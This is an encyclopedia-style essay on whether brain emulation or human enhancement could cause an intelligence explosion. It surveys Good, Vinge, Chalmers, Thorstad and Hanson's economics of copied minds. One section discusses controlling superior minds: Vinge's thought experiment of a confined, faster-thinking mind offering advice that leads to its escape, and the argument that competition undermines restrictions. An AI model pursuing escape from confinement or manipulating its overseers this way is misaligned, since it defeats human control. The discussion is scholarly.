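# Intelligence explosion through brain emulation and human enhancement

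## What emulation, enhancement and an intelligence explosion are

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would scan a particular brain and run a software model of it that thinks, learns and behaves as the original would. Cognitive enhancement means raising human intelligence by embryo selection, gene editing, drugs, brain implants or other means. Some philosophers, computer scientists and economists have argued that either one could set off an intelligence explosion, in which more intelligent minds produce still more intelligent minds at an increasing pace, and that humans as they are now would no longer run the world by the end of it. No intelligence explosion has happened. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), Anders Sandberg called emulation of a human brain far outside current capabilities and possibly not feasible even in theory. He still thought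 the subject worth watching because adapting to such a technology might take decades.

### Good's argument

Discussions of an intelligence explosion usually start with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some later quotations of the passage leave out this condition.

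Good wrote about machines, though he expected their designers to need a better understanding of the human brain or of human thought. His reasoning applies to a mind made of anything, provided that it is better than its makers at making minds and that the method of making them can still be improved. An emulated neuroscientist who works out how to improve emulations would meet these conditions, as would a geneticist, herself the product of embryo selection, who finds better variants to select. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, later reduced the requirement to a "self-amplifying" capacity, one whose growth brings at least a proportionate growth in the ability to create minds that have it.

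The same logic applies to enhanced people as to machines, with two differences. First, the cycle may be much slower, since revising software might take days while a child takes two or three decades to become a researcher. Second, Good's machine is by definition better than people at everything, including design, but enhanced people might be better at law and mathematics and hardly better at enhancement, in which case the process would not sustain itself.

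A speed explosion is a related idea that requires no gain in intelligence. Minds running on computers design faster computers, move onto them, and so finish the next design sooner. If each doubling of speed takes two years of the designers' own working time, the first takes two calendar years, the second one year, the third six months, and the sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never passes four years. Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, noted that in practice such a series would stop at a bottleneck, such as the time it takes to build the computers, or at a fundamental limit. A living brain cannot speed up this way because nobody can move it onto faster hardware.

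### Vinge's second route

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, widened the argument to include people. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might appear: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Vinge observed that most people thought only of an AI project. He called the approach through networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, and suspected that it was much easier than building an AI. He reasoned that the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, so building on human abilities should be easier than first working out what humans are and then building machines that match them in every respect.

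Many of Vinge's examples are modest. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, and he guessed that a PhD with a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. His more ambitious examples link computers directly to the brain. A link carrying 100 bits per second would help stroke victims. A link through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but only if engineers understood the fine structure of vision and could place an enormous array of electrodes precisely. Adding a new channel would be far harder than using one the brain already has, so Vinge proposed experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the interface.

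Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was the safer approach, but he ended up unsure. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans' evolutionary history makes them treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

### The two routes in outline

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists three technologies that emulation requires: scanning a brain in enough detail, translating the scans into a model, and hardware to run the model. Sandberg adds two other requirements, a project with the budget to buy that hardware and a real or virtual body for the emulation.

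Researchers don't yet know how much detail a human brain emulation would need. It might need only simple models of the neurons and a connectome, which is a map of the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. It might also need the state of every membrane, or the concentrations of the chemicals that carry signals between cells. Researchers already have a connectome for the whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*.

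Brain emulation research could also succeed only in part. A partial brain emulation is a working model of some of the brain's parts or learning rules, but not of a whole person. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom expected a crude technique to produce a "distorted human-ish mind" before anyone achieved a faithful copy. He thought the research would probably contribute to AI modelled on the brain even earlier.

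Enhancement covers a looser family of methods. Prospective parents can choose among embryos by polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Gene editing would change the variants themselves. Drugs, surgery and implants act on a brain that already exists, and Chalmers also lists education and surrounding the brain with ever better tools as possible methods. *Superintelligence 6*, a later post for the same reading group, describes diminishing returns for drugs. Improvement through genetic methods is expected to get easier as the techniques mature and then harder again, with the time children take to grow up limiting the pace throughout.

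An emulation starts with the same abilities as the person it copies, and its first gains come from the way it runs. An enhanced person starts with a better brain but still has the other human limits, including the need for sleep, a single body and a long education.

### What a mind gains by becoming software

Sotala's survey of digital minds covers both emulations, which he calls uploads, and AI designed from scratch. Five of the advantages he discusses matter most for emulations: speed, copying, backup, editing and sharing what one copy has learned.

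A mind that runs just 10 per cent faster than its rivals gains more than a month of thinking time every year. But running faster depends on the kind of computing power available. Recent hardware has gained power mostly by adding processors that work in parallel, and Amdahl's law limits the speed-up they can provide. If a fraction *f* of a task can run in parallel on *n* processors, the speed-up is 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). With *f* at 95 per cent, a thousand processors make the task less than twenty times faster. The brain is massively parallel, which favours emulation, but Sotala acknowledged that extra processors might act more like a larger working memory than a faster clock.

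Copying emulations would change the supply of skilled minds. Producing a human worker takes nine months of gestation and two or three decades of growth and schooling, and Sotala cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising a child to eighteen in the United States. Another copy of a trained emulation would require only access to hardware to run it, so the number of emulations would depend on the number of computers.

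The same property allows emulations to be backed up. An operator could save an emulation in a rested and motivated state, run it until it tired, delete it and start again from the saved version. Sotala took this example from the researcher Carl Shulman. The practice would be convenient, but it raises an ethical question. Back-ups also make experiments on the mind less risky for the project, though the copies would still be at risk. Researchers could try an alteration on thousands of copies, test them over a long period, and keep only the versions that improved.

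Emulations are harder to edit than designed AI. Engineers can build an AI to be easy to understand and modify, and it may even read its own design documents, but nobody designed the brain to be easy to understand. An emulation might still use the methods of human enhancement by imitating in software the effects of a drug, a surgical operation or a genetic change. Such changes might also harm it. In Sotala's example, an emulation removes its grief for dead friends by giving itself the delusion that they are alive, and afterwards no longer wants the delusion removed.

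Emulations could share skills in two ways. The easy way is to have one emulation study for ten years and then copy it, so that every new copy has the training. The hard way is to take what one copy has learned and add it to another that has meanwhile learned something else. This works only to the extent that skills form separable modules, and it is uncertain whether they do in a human brain.

According to Sotala, most of these advantages depend on how fast hardware improves and how easily minds can be modified. Once an emulation works, speeding it up, copying it and backing it up require only computers, not a theory of how the brain produces thought. Editing it or merging skills would require such a theory or a great deal of trial and error. Early emulations might therefore be fast and numerous long before they were any cleverer than the people scanned.

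### Forms of superintelligence

Bostrom defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His earlier essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, doesn't specify what the intellect must be made of, so even cultured brain tissue could qualify. The essay excludes companies and the scientific community. Although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects, and they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

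His 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster, and the simplest case is an emulation on fast hardware. In his illustration, recorded in the reading notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times human speed could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. A thousand years is about 8.8 million hours, which a millionfold speedup would reduce to 8.8 hours. The speedup applies only to thinking, so the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind, and a cell culture or a building site would run no faster under its supervision.

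A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. According to *Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's summary of the chapter, it is best at work that its members can divide and do in parallel, and adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, though it is not necessarily faster.

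Vinge had similarly distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind sped up, from a "strong" kind. He asked whether a thousand years of dog life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. The question is a good one, but the analogy is weaker for people, because human researchers accumulate knowledge and build tools to extend their abilities, and a thousand years of that has produced a great deal.

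Emulation leads directly to the speed form, because emulations can run on fast hardware, and to the collective form, because they can be copied. It leads to the quality form only if the emulations are edited, or if many fast emulations together discover a way to reach it. Enhancement raises the quality of individual minds, within the limits of biology, and a large enhanced population could form a better collective, but there is no comparable gain in speed. Vinge's networks of people and computers lead directly to the collective form.

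### Growth, intelligence and control

"Post-human" has more than one meaning. In an online debate on Vinge's ideas, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) used "posthuman" for a kind of being, and asked whether humans could understand such a being any better than an insect understands human society. The notion of a post-human transition is more useful for questions of power. It refers to the change from a world directed by unmodified humans to one directed by emulated, enhanced or successor minds. This change could happen without anyone dying, and the successors could regard themselves as human.

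The transition is controllable if the people alive at its start, or institutions they accept, can slow, steer or stop it. They may have one of these powers without the others. Vinge thought people could not prevent the transition, because every advance in automation gives such a competitive advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else develops it first. But he believed they could set the initial conditions, which is a weak form of steering.

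Writers often treat three separate claims as one: that growth would speed up, that intelligence would far exceed the human range, and that humans would lose control. Vinge asserted all three within a few paragraphs, ending with "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Each can be true without the others. Large numbers of copied but ordinary workers, "copyable human capital" in Sandberg's phrase, could multiply economic output even if no mind were more intelligent than the people scanned. A few minds far more intelligent than humans might change growth little for years if using their ideas required slow experiments and new factories.

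Loss of control does not depend on a sudden leap either. Sotala warned that debates over whether a digital mind could become superintelligent in weeks or hours distract from slower dangers. Digital minds might stay weak for a long time until a hardware or software breakthrough made them much stronger, or rival coalitions might hold each other in check until something upset the balance.

Good's condition of docility presupposes that a superior mind could remain under control. The engineer Eric Drexler argued that physical confinement or built-in rules would allow people to use such minds safely. Vinge disagreed. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and over several such years the prisoner would surely think of "helpful advice"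 that would incidentally lead to escape. He also expected that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the mind less able, so competitors would favour the dangerous versions.

The thought experiment is weaker than it looks when applied to emulations, because whoever owns the computer can slow it down or pause it. Vinge's point about competition is harder to answer, because an owner who runs emulations slowly for safety gives up the advantage that made them worth building.

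Since nobody has observed such a transition, all the evidence is indirect, and each kind bears on a different part of the case. Philosophical argument can show whether the conclusion follows from its premises, but not when the transition would happen. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, and none was. Economic models show how copyable workers would affect wages and output if the models' assumptions held. The record of past growth and research indicates whether more research effort has brought faster progress. Estimates of what emulation would require come from neuroscience and computing, but they may rest on little more than expert guesses, as Sandberg admitted of his own. Genetic evidence is based on measurements of real people, but it covers only the range of people who have already lived. The claim about control depends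 most on reasoning about who would hold power among copied or enhanced minds, which can only be done by analogy from human institutions and from the theory of competition.

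## The philosophical argument for an explosion, and the objections to it

Good made his argument in a few sentences, and a reader can accept or reject it without noticing which step was decisive. In 2010 Chalmers broke it into three premises so that opponents would have to say which one they deny:

1. There will be AI of at least human level before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
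3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon be superintelligence.

If all three are true, superintelligence will exist before too long. "AI" here includes emulations and people whose thinking depends partly on implants. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. He defines superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

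Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. The definition has to be this narrow because if a defeater were anything that might prevent superintelligence, the conclusion would be true by definition. A shortage of resources is a borderline case, since one could call it a defeater or say that a system without the resources never had the capacity.

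### Emulation and the first premise

Chalmers uses emulation mainly to support the first premise. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation would be AI. Philosophers have disputed every step. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that a computer could emulate human thought. John Searle and Ned Block held that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind.

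Chalmers replies that Dreyfus and Penrose both allow the brain to be a mechanical system of some kind. Penrose thinks it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but if so, engineers could build an artificial system that uses the same processes. The premise then holds, but such a device might not be a program that an operator can copy and back up, which could make emulation less useful as a technology. In reply to Searle and Block, Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so an emulation with no inner life would still transform the world if it designed better emulations. He leaves one objection open, the dualist view that nonphysical processes act on the brain and that nobody could reproduce them, though he sees little evidence for it.

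Chalmers also argues from evolution. If a blind process produced human intelligence, people using foresight should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligence might evolve only by extraordinary luck. Nobody would exist to ask the question on planets without that luck, so the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth may be weak evidence of how hard it is to produce. In his 2012 response to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation to support the premise. He thought that researchers would probably be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for the remaining structure of the brain and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

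### Whether emulation can be extended

For the second premise, Chalmers relies on an "extendible method", which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Most software is extendible, but ordinary reproduction isn't because, as he points out, doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Emulation is not clearly extendible either. A better scan makes the copy more faithful, but a perfectly faithful copy is only as intelligent as the person scanned. Researchers would have a working mind without knowing why it works or which parts to change.

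Emulation could still help people find another method. Emulated researchers running on fast hardware or in large groups might develop a different kind of AI sooner than biological researchers could. Researchers might also modify the emulations, or use them to learn how the brain produces thought. Igor Aleksander, one of the commentators, objected that nobody could design a mind above the human level without complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers answered that brute-force copying could come first and the theory later, once researchers had an emulation to experiment on.

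This is a reasonable answer, but it means that emulation by itself no longer leads beyond the human level, only to a research programme in which experiments are unusually easy because the researchers can read every variable and undo every change. How soon that programme would succeed depends on how hard the brain is to understand even under those conditions, and no philosophical argument can settle that.

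Enhancement does not need the argument's first premise, because it begins with people who already exist. An enhanced person might discover methods of enhancement that nobody else could, and use them to produce someone more able still. Genetic engineering might also turn reproduction into an extendible method. But Chalmers expects the speed of biological processing, and perhaps the architecture of the brain, to limit any system with a biological core, so he thinks enhancement would be at best the first stage of an explosion. After that, someone would have to remove the biological core or design a new kind of mind.

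### The proportionality thesis

The third premise comes from Good and depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

His formal version shows why the conclusion needs the thesis. Let *G* be the capacity that is supposed to grow, measured as a positive number, and let *G*′ be the highest *G* that a system can give to something it creates. Suppose people can create a system whose *G* is δ times their own, where δ is greater than 1. If the thesis is true, this system also has at least δ times their *G*′, so it can create a successor with at least δ times its own *G*. The successor can do the same, and after *n* generations *G* has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. With gains of 10 per cent, δ is 1.1, and 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold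 increase.

If the thesis fails and returns diminish, a gain of 10 per cent might lead to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each generation would still be more intelligent than the last, but intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above the starting point.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, raised this possibility against the argument. Chalmers replied that he had stipulated a minimum gain for each generation, so the increases could not shrink towards nothing. That is formally correct, but it leaves open whether gains of that size would continue. Chalmers acknowledged that this was the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

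The thesis only has to hold within one class of systems, for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that match people's intuitive judgements. He also shows that the argument does not need the notion of general intelligence, provided that improving some self-amplifying capacity, such as programming ability, also improves other important abilities. For emulation, that capacity would have to be skill at improving emulations.

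The evidence he offers for the thesis is thin. He compares Alan Turing with an average person and suggests that a relatively small difference in design capacity made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes three criticisms of this example. It comes from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it cannot show that returns would persist through a long series of improvements. Thorstad also argues that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design computers, so intelligence and design ability must be different. Finally, it is not obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything themselves. This last criticism is the most serious, because the thesis is about what a creation can go on to create.

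A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody of the argument. Suppose we could teach someone to surpass every existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is itself a kind of teaching, this "superteacher" could produce still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suggested that ordinary training may not be able to produce a superteacher, that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not turn out pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that the capacity of the brain may impose diminishing returns. He noted that a defender of Good could say the design of AI is different in these respects. Enhancement through education, however, faces all three objections. An emulation that nobody knows how to edit is in much the same position as the superteacher's pupils, since it can learn more but its brain stays as it was.

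### The speed explosion and its limits

A speed explosion does not need the proportionality thesis, since the designers only have to run faster. Chalmers traces the idea to Ray Solomonoff's 1985 work and a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. If each doubling of speed takes the designers two years of their own working time, *n* doublings take 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) calendar years. The total approaches a limit of four years, and nearly all of the speedup comes just before it. After ten doublings the designers run 1,024 times faster, with about a day and a half left before the limit. After twenty they run about a million times faster, and infinitely many more doublings would have to happen in the remaining two minutes.

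Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out, because relativity and quantum mechanics, or just a finite supply of energy, would stop the series. He claims only that speed might reach the physical limit, and that this limit is probably far above the brain's speed.

However, a ceiling on speed would not make the process slow. In his combined example, each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10 per cent more intelligent. Suppose hardware stops improving after ten doublings, but each further gain in intelligence still takes two years of working time. At 1,024 times human speed, two years of work take about 17 hours. The 39 generations still needed for a hundredfold gain in intelligence would take about four weeks.

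A fixed delay matters much more. If each doubling also requires six months to build and install the new hardware, twenty doublings take about fourteen years instead of four, and no doubling can take less than six months. The assumption that each doubling takes the same two years of work is also doubtful, because chip designers have needed more and more research effort for each one.

Chalmers distinguishes speed from intelligence in his argument, so running faster doesn't count as becoming more intelligent. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter discussed this distinction in his 2012 commentary, and Chalmers agreed with him that the boundary is hard to draw. Chalmers imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did over five years in the Manhattan Project, and thought it would be at least as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs. Such a being would do the work about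 158 million times faster. But much of the project went into building reactors and uranium plants, and a being that only thought faster would still have had to wait for them.

Hutter also asked whether anyone could observe an explosion. If everything in a simulated society sped up equally, including the clocks, the inhabitants might not notice. Chalmers thought that in practice they probably would, either by comparing themselves with processes that had not sped up or because improved algorithms would change how they thought.

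How an explosion would look from the outside depends on whether it is inward, with more computation packed into the same hardware, or outward, with the growing society taking over more resources. Chalmers expected even an inward explosion to have external effects. An outward one might bring a brief period of contact with outsiders "or alternatively, sudden death". He agreed with Hutter that outsiders were unlikely to observe the whole process. If so, people who had not been emulated would struggle to steer it once it began.

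### Minds that might decline to continue

Chalmers doubts that human intelligence is near an upper limit, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached one. He takes diminishing returns more seriously. He also allows that a self-amplifying skill might bring few other abilities with it, so that programming could improve without limit while the ability to make peace did not. But he thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation. People may choose not to create minds above the human level, or may stop others from doing so, and the new minds may decide that creating successors is not in their interest.

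Emulations and enhanced people would have especially clear reasons to hesitate to create successors. An emulated engineer asked to design her own replacement can work out what will happen to her afterwards. Chalmers argues that one mind that strongly wanted to create successors could overcome everyone else's reluctance, but only if it came first, since otherwise existing minds of similar ability might be able to block it. When he discussed a government ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not impose one, for fear that a foreign power would get there first.

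### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, attacked the argument's idea of intelligence in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In a summary reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet describes the brain as one part of a system that also includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. He thinks the environment, not the brain, is now the bottleneck, and that most human intelligence is in civilisation rather than in individual brains. According to the news site Mind Matters (2018), he also observed that no single human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than its own, and he expected progress to stay linear.

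Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Much of the exchange concerns the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Chollet concluded from the theorem that general intelligence does not exist.

Yudkowsky's counterexample is a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the probability of heads at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), which is one half with no data and five sixths after four heads in a row. The rule cannot beat chance on truly random sequences, but it soon learns any fixed bias, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts heads with probability 0.73. The world is full of regularities, and a method that can learn more kinds of them is more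 general in the sense that matters. This answers the objection based on the theorem, but it leaves open how far generality can rise above the human level.

Chollet also cited feral children, who grow up outside human culture and do not acquire language or ordinary human abilities. Yudkowsky replied that children have almost always grown up around other people, so evolution did not select for brains that could develop without them. He concluded that feral children reveal little about what a designer could achieve. Either way, the example has little force against emulation, because a scan of an educated adult would already contain that person's language, schooling and professional training.

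The environment is a more serious difficulty. Chalmers replied to earlier critics who stressed embodiment and culture that a project could simulate the surroundings as well as the brain. Simulation might provide a body or a community of colleagues, but it would not reveal an unknown fact about cell biology. A simulated laboratory can only return results that follow from what its programmers already know how to model, so even an emulated scientist with a thousand years to think would need somebody outside the simulation to run the experiment.

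Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, similarly distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technological artifacts. A single emulation could become very intelligent and still have little techne if it controlled no tools. But if most human ability belongs to civilisation, as Chollet holds, copying is the more promising route to an explosion, because a large population of emulations could form its own civilisation. MIRI's brief reply is that it makes little practical difference whether one agent or a hundred do the work, if the whole behaves coherently.

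### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to leave humans orders of magnitude behind. Even exponential growth might take a long time to produce such a gap. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

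Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that past accelerations are a poor guide. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population growth that reached infinity in 2026, but population growth then slowed. Thorstad expects the growth of intelligence to slow for similar reasons. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and better researchers cannot change this, because the remaining problems are themselves harder. Materials, energy and the laws of physics also limit growth. A single component that is hard to improve can hold back the whole system, as in Amdahl's law.

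His most specific evidence concerns computing. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling grew only linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

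The chess and Go results are less clear than they look because they use Elo ratings. Every 400 Elo points multiply a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had admitted that this rescaling problem affects his own argument, and it affects his critics' arguments too.

The evidence on hardware also bears less directly on emulation than on designed AI, because an emulation's owner does not need to convert computing power into intelligence. Twice the hardware runs the same mind twice as fast, up to a point, or runs two copies of it. Twice as much thinking may not produce twice as much progress, however, because the problem of ideas getting harder to find still applies in full.

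Thorstad discusses emulation when considering Bostrom's reasons for expecting improvement to get easier. Bostrom suggested that once a first emulation existed, engineers might simplify its model of the neurons so that it ran faster, or scan other people and add their abilities to those already available. Thorstad finds this quite plausible as an account of how any new technology improves after its introduction. But he sees no reason to think the gains would be large or lasting enough to produce superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom himself expected diminishing returns, perhaps soon.

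Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in his 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the published abstract. "Undersupported" fits his argument better. He shows that Chalmers and Bostrom have not established sustained acceleration, and he gives good reasons to expect a slowdown at some point. He doesn't show where the slowdown would begin, and it could be below the human level or far above it. His reasons therefore don't support his stronger claim that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial.

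### What the premises say about pace

Chalmers's premises give the conditions for an explosion but barely determine how long it would take. The 49 gains of 10 per cent would take about 1,200 years if each needed a human generation of 25 years, and about four years if each needed a month. The proportionality thesis holds equally in both cases. To argue that the explosion would happen soon, and not just eventually, Chalmers adds that minds above the human level will run on hardware much faster than the brain. That is a fair assumption about emulations if the hardware exists, but it is false of enhanced people.

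The economist Robin Hanson objected, by contrast, that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He argued that ordinary progress would eventually lead to superintelligence anyway, because culture develops and average IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the timing. Three points a decade is 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people more intelligent than anyone alive today but would not create a gap like the one between a human and a mouse. This reply makes sense only if the speed of the process is part of the claim, and the premises support that part least.

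The word "explosion" doesn't imply an agreed speed. According to *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Good was thinking mainly of how the process would begin, and less of its extent or later speed. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest. The balance grows exponentially, but the owner never experiences a "wealth explosion".

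The uncertainty about pace matters less for who would run the world. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A post-human transition might not require research to go further than that. Large numbers of fast, copied minds of ordinary human ability could end up running most institutions even if the proportionality thesis failed after a few generations.

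## Economic models of minds that can be copied

Robin Hanson has studied how copied workers would affect an economy, in a 1994 essay, a 2001 growth model and a 2016 book. His argument doesn't depend on the proportionality thesis, because it requires only copies of ordinary ability. He starts by observing that an economy can quickly produce more machines but not more skilled people. Hanson (2012) writes in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* that one person with 1,000 machines is not much more productive than the same person with 500. The shortage of people therefore limits the value of machines, and copying would end that shortage.

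### Copying on credit

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) imagines an emulated contract lawyer who has no particular wish for more people like herself. When someone offers to pay for a copy of her, she might agree if she expects the copy to find life worth living, which depends on whether it can earn enough to cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the price of its own brain and body and repay the loan from its wages. The lawyer and her copies can keep making the same decision until wages fall to the lowest that any emulated contract lawyer will accept.

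Even if most emulations refused to copy themselves, the argument would hold as long as a few were willing and could not conspire to keep their wages high. A large fraction of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person. Many existing lawyers would lose their work even though the total number of lawyers had risen. Lenders could pay for copies to train in trades that no emulation had yet learned, so the same would happen in those trades, but more slowly.

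An emulated copy can start work immediately, so the population could grow as fast as factories could build brains and bodies and lenders would finance them. Hanson expected some delays at first, because firms need time to absorb new workers, people learn most jobs from their co-workers, and a large family of copies may lack the variety of thought that creative work requires. He still expected wages to fall for both humans and emulations, while total wealth rose.

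Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives a more definite estimate than his earlier work of how far wages would fall. In the book's scenario, almost all wages are within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its supporting utilities once about 1,000 people have become emulations competing for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Such competition would also favour emulations with particular values, but the wage argument does not depend on which ones.

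The sociologist James Hughes described the scenario as one in which superior machine-based people put ordinary humans out of work. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), Hanson replied that his main argument was that emulations would be much cheaper than humans, even if they were no more capable. He thought wages could stay far above the cost of making a copy only if governments prevented the vast majority of possible copies from existing.

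### Labour as a kind of capital

Economists often describe production with the equation

*Y* = *A* *K*ᵃ *L*¹⁻ᵃ

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent *a* lies between 0 and 1, and one third is a common value. If the amount of labour is fixed, doubling the capital multiplies output by 2ᵃ, or about 1.26. The next doubling costs twice as much and again adds only 26 per cent. The return on each extra dollar keeps falling, so investment alone cannot sustain growth.

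Now suppose that emulations can do any work people can, and that the hardware for one copy costs *c* dollars. Investors with total wealth *W* can divide it between machines and copies. They produce the most by spending the fraction *a* on machines and the rest on copies, so *K* = *aW* and *L* = (1 − *a*)*W*/*c*. The equation becomes

*Y* = *A* *a*ᵃ ((1 − *a*)/*c*)¹⁻ᵃ *W*

The factors multiplying *W* stay constant as long as technology and the price of hardware do, so doubling wealth doubles output, however large the economy already is. Labour has become another kind of capital, so the return on investment no longer falls as wealth grows.

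The wage follows from the same reasoning. Investors buy copies as long as a dollar spent on them earns more than a dollar spent on machines. Once both earn the same annual return *r*, each copy brings in its running costs plus *rc* dollars a year, where *rc* is the rent on its hardware. A human who does the same work cannot charge more than those running costs plus the rent.

Suppose each copy produces 60,000 dollars a year after its running costs, and the owners spend all of it on more copies. If the hardware costs 1,000,000 dollars per copy, the population of copies grows at a continuous rate of 6 per cent a year, and the economy doubles in ln 2/0.06 years, or about 11.6 years. If the hardware costs 10,000 dollars, the rate is 600 per cent and the economy doubles in about six weeks. The minds are identical in both cases, so the effect of copying depends heavily on the cost of the hardware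 needed to run an emulation.

The six-week figure is too optimistic, partly because the example assumes that a copy still produces 60,000 dollars however cheap and numerous copies become. In the equation, each copy has fewer machines to work with as copies get cheaper. If *a* is one third, a hundredfold fall in the price of hardware multiplies the growth rate by 100 to the power of two thirds, or about 22. An economy that had been growing at 6 per cent a year would then double in about six and a half months.

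Second, people do not reinvest everything they earn. If they reinvested half, each doubling would take twice as long. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) distinguished a slow mode of growth, in which people's impatience limits rates of return, from a fast mode, in which the world's wealth limits investment. The worked example assumes the fast mode. Returns of several hundred per cent a year would strongly encourage saving, but the owners would presumably still want to consume some of their earnings.

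### Hanson's growth model

Hanson made more cautious assumptions in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). The model covers any machine that can substitute for human labour, and he gave uploading as one way to build them. Its production equation has three inputs: labour with an exponent of 0.25, ordinary computers with 0.02, and all other capital with 0.5. These exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input multiplies output by only 1.71. But Hanson also made some generous assumptions, including that factories deliver new machines instantly and that the machines never wear out.

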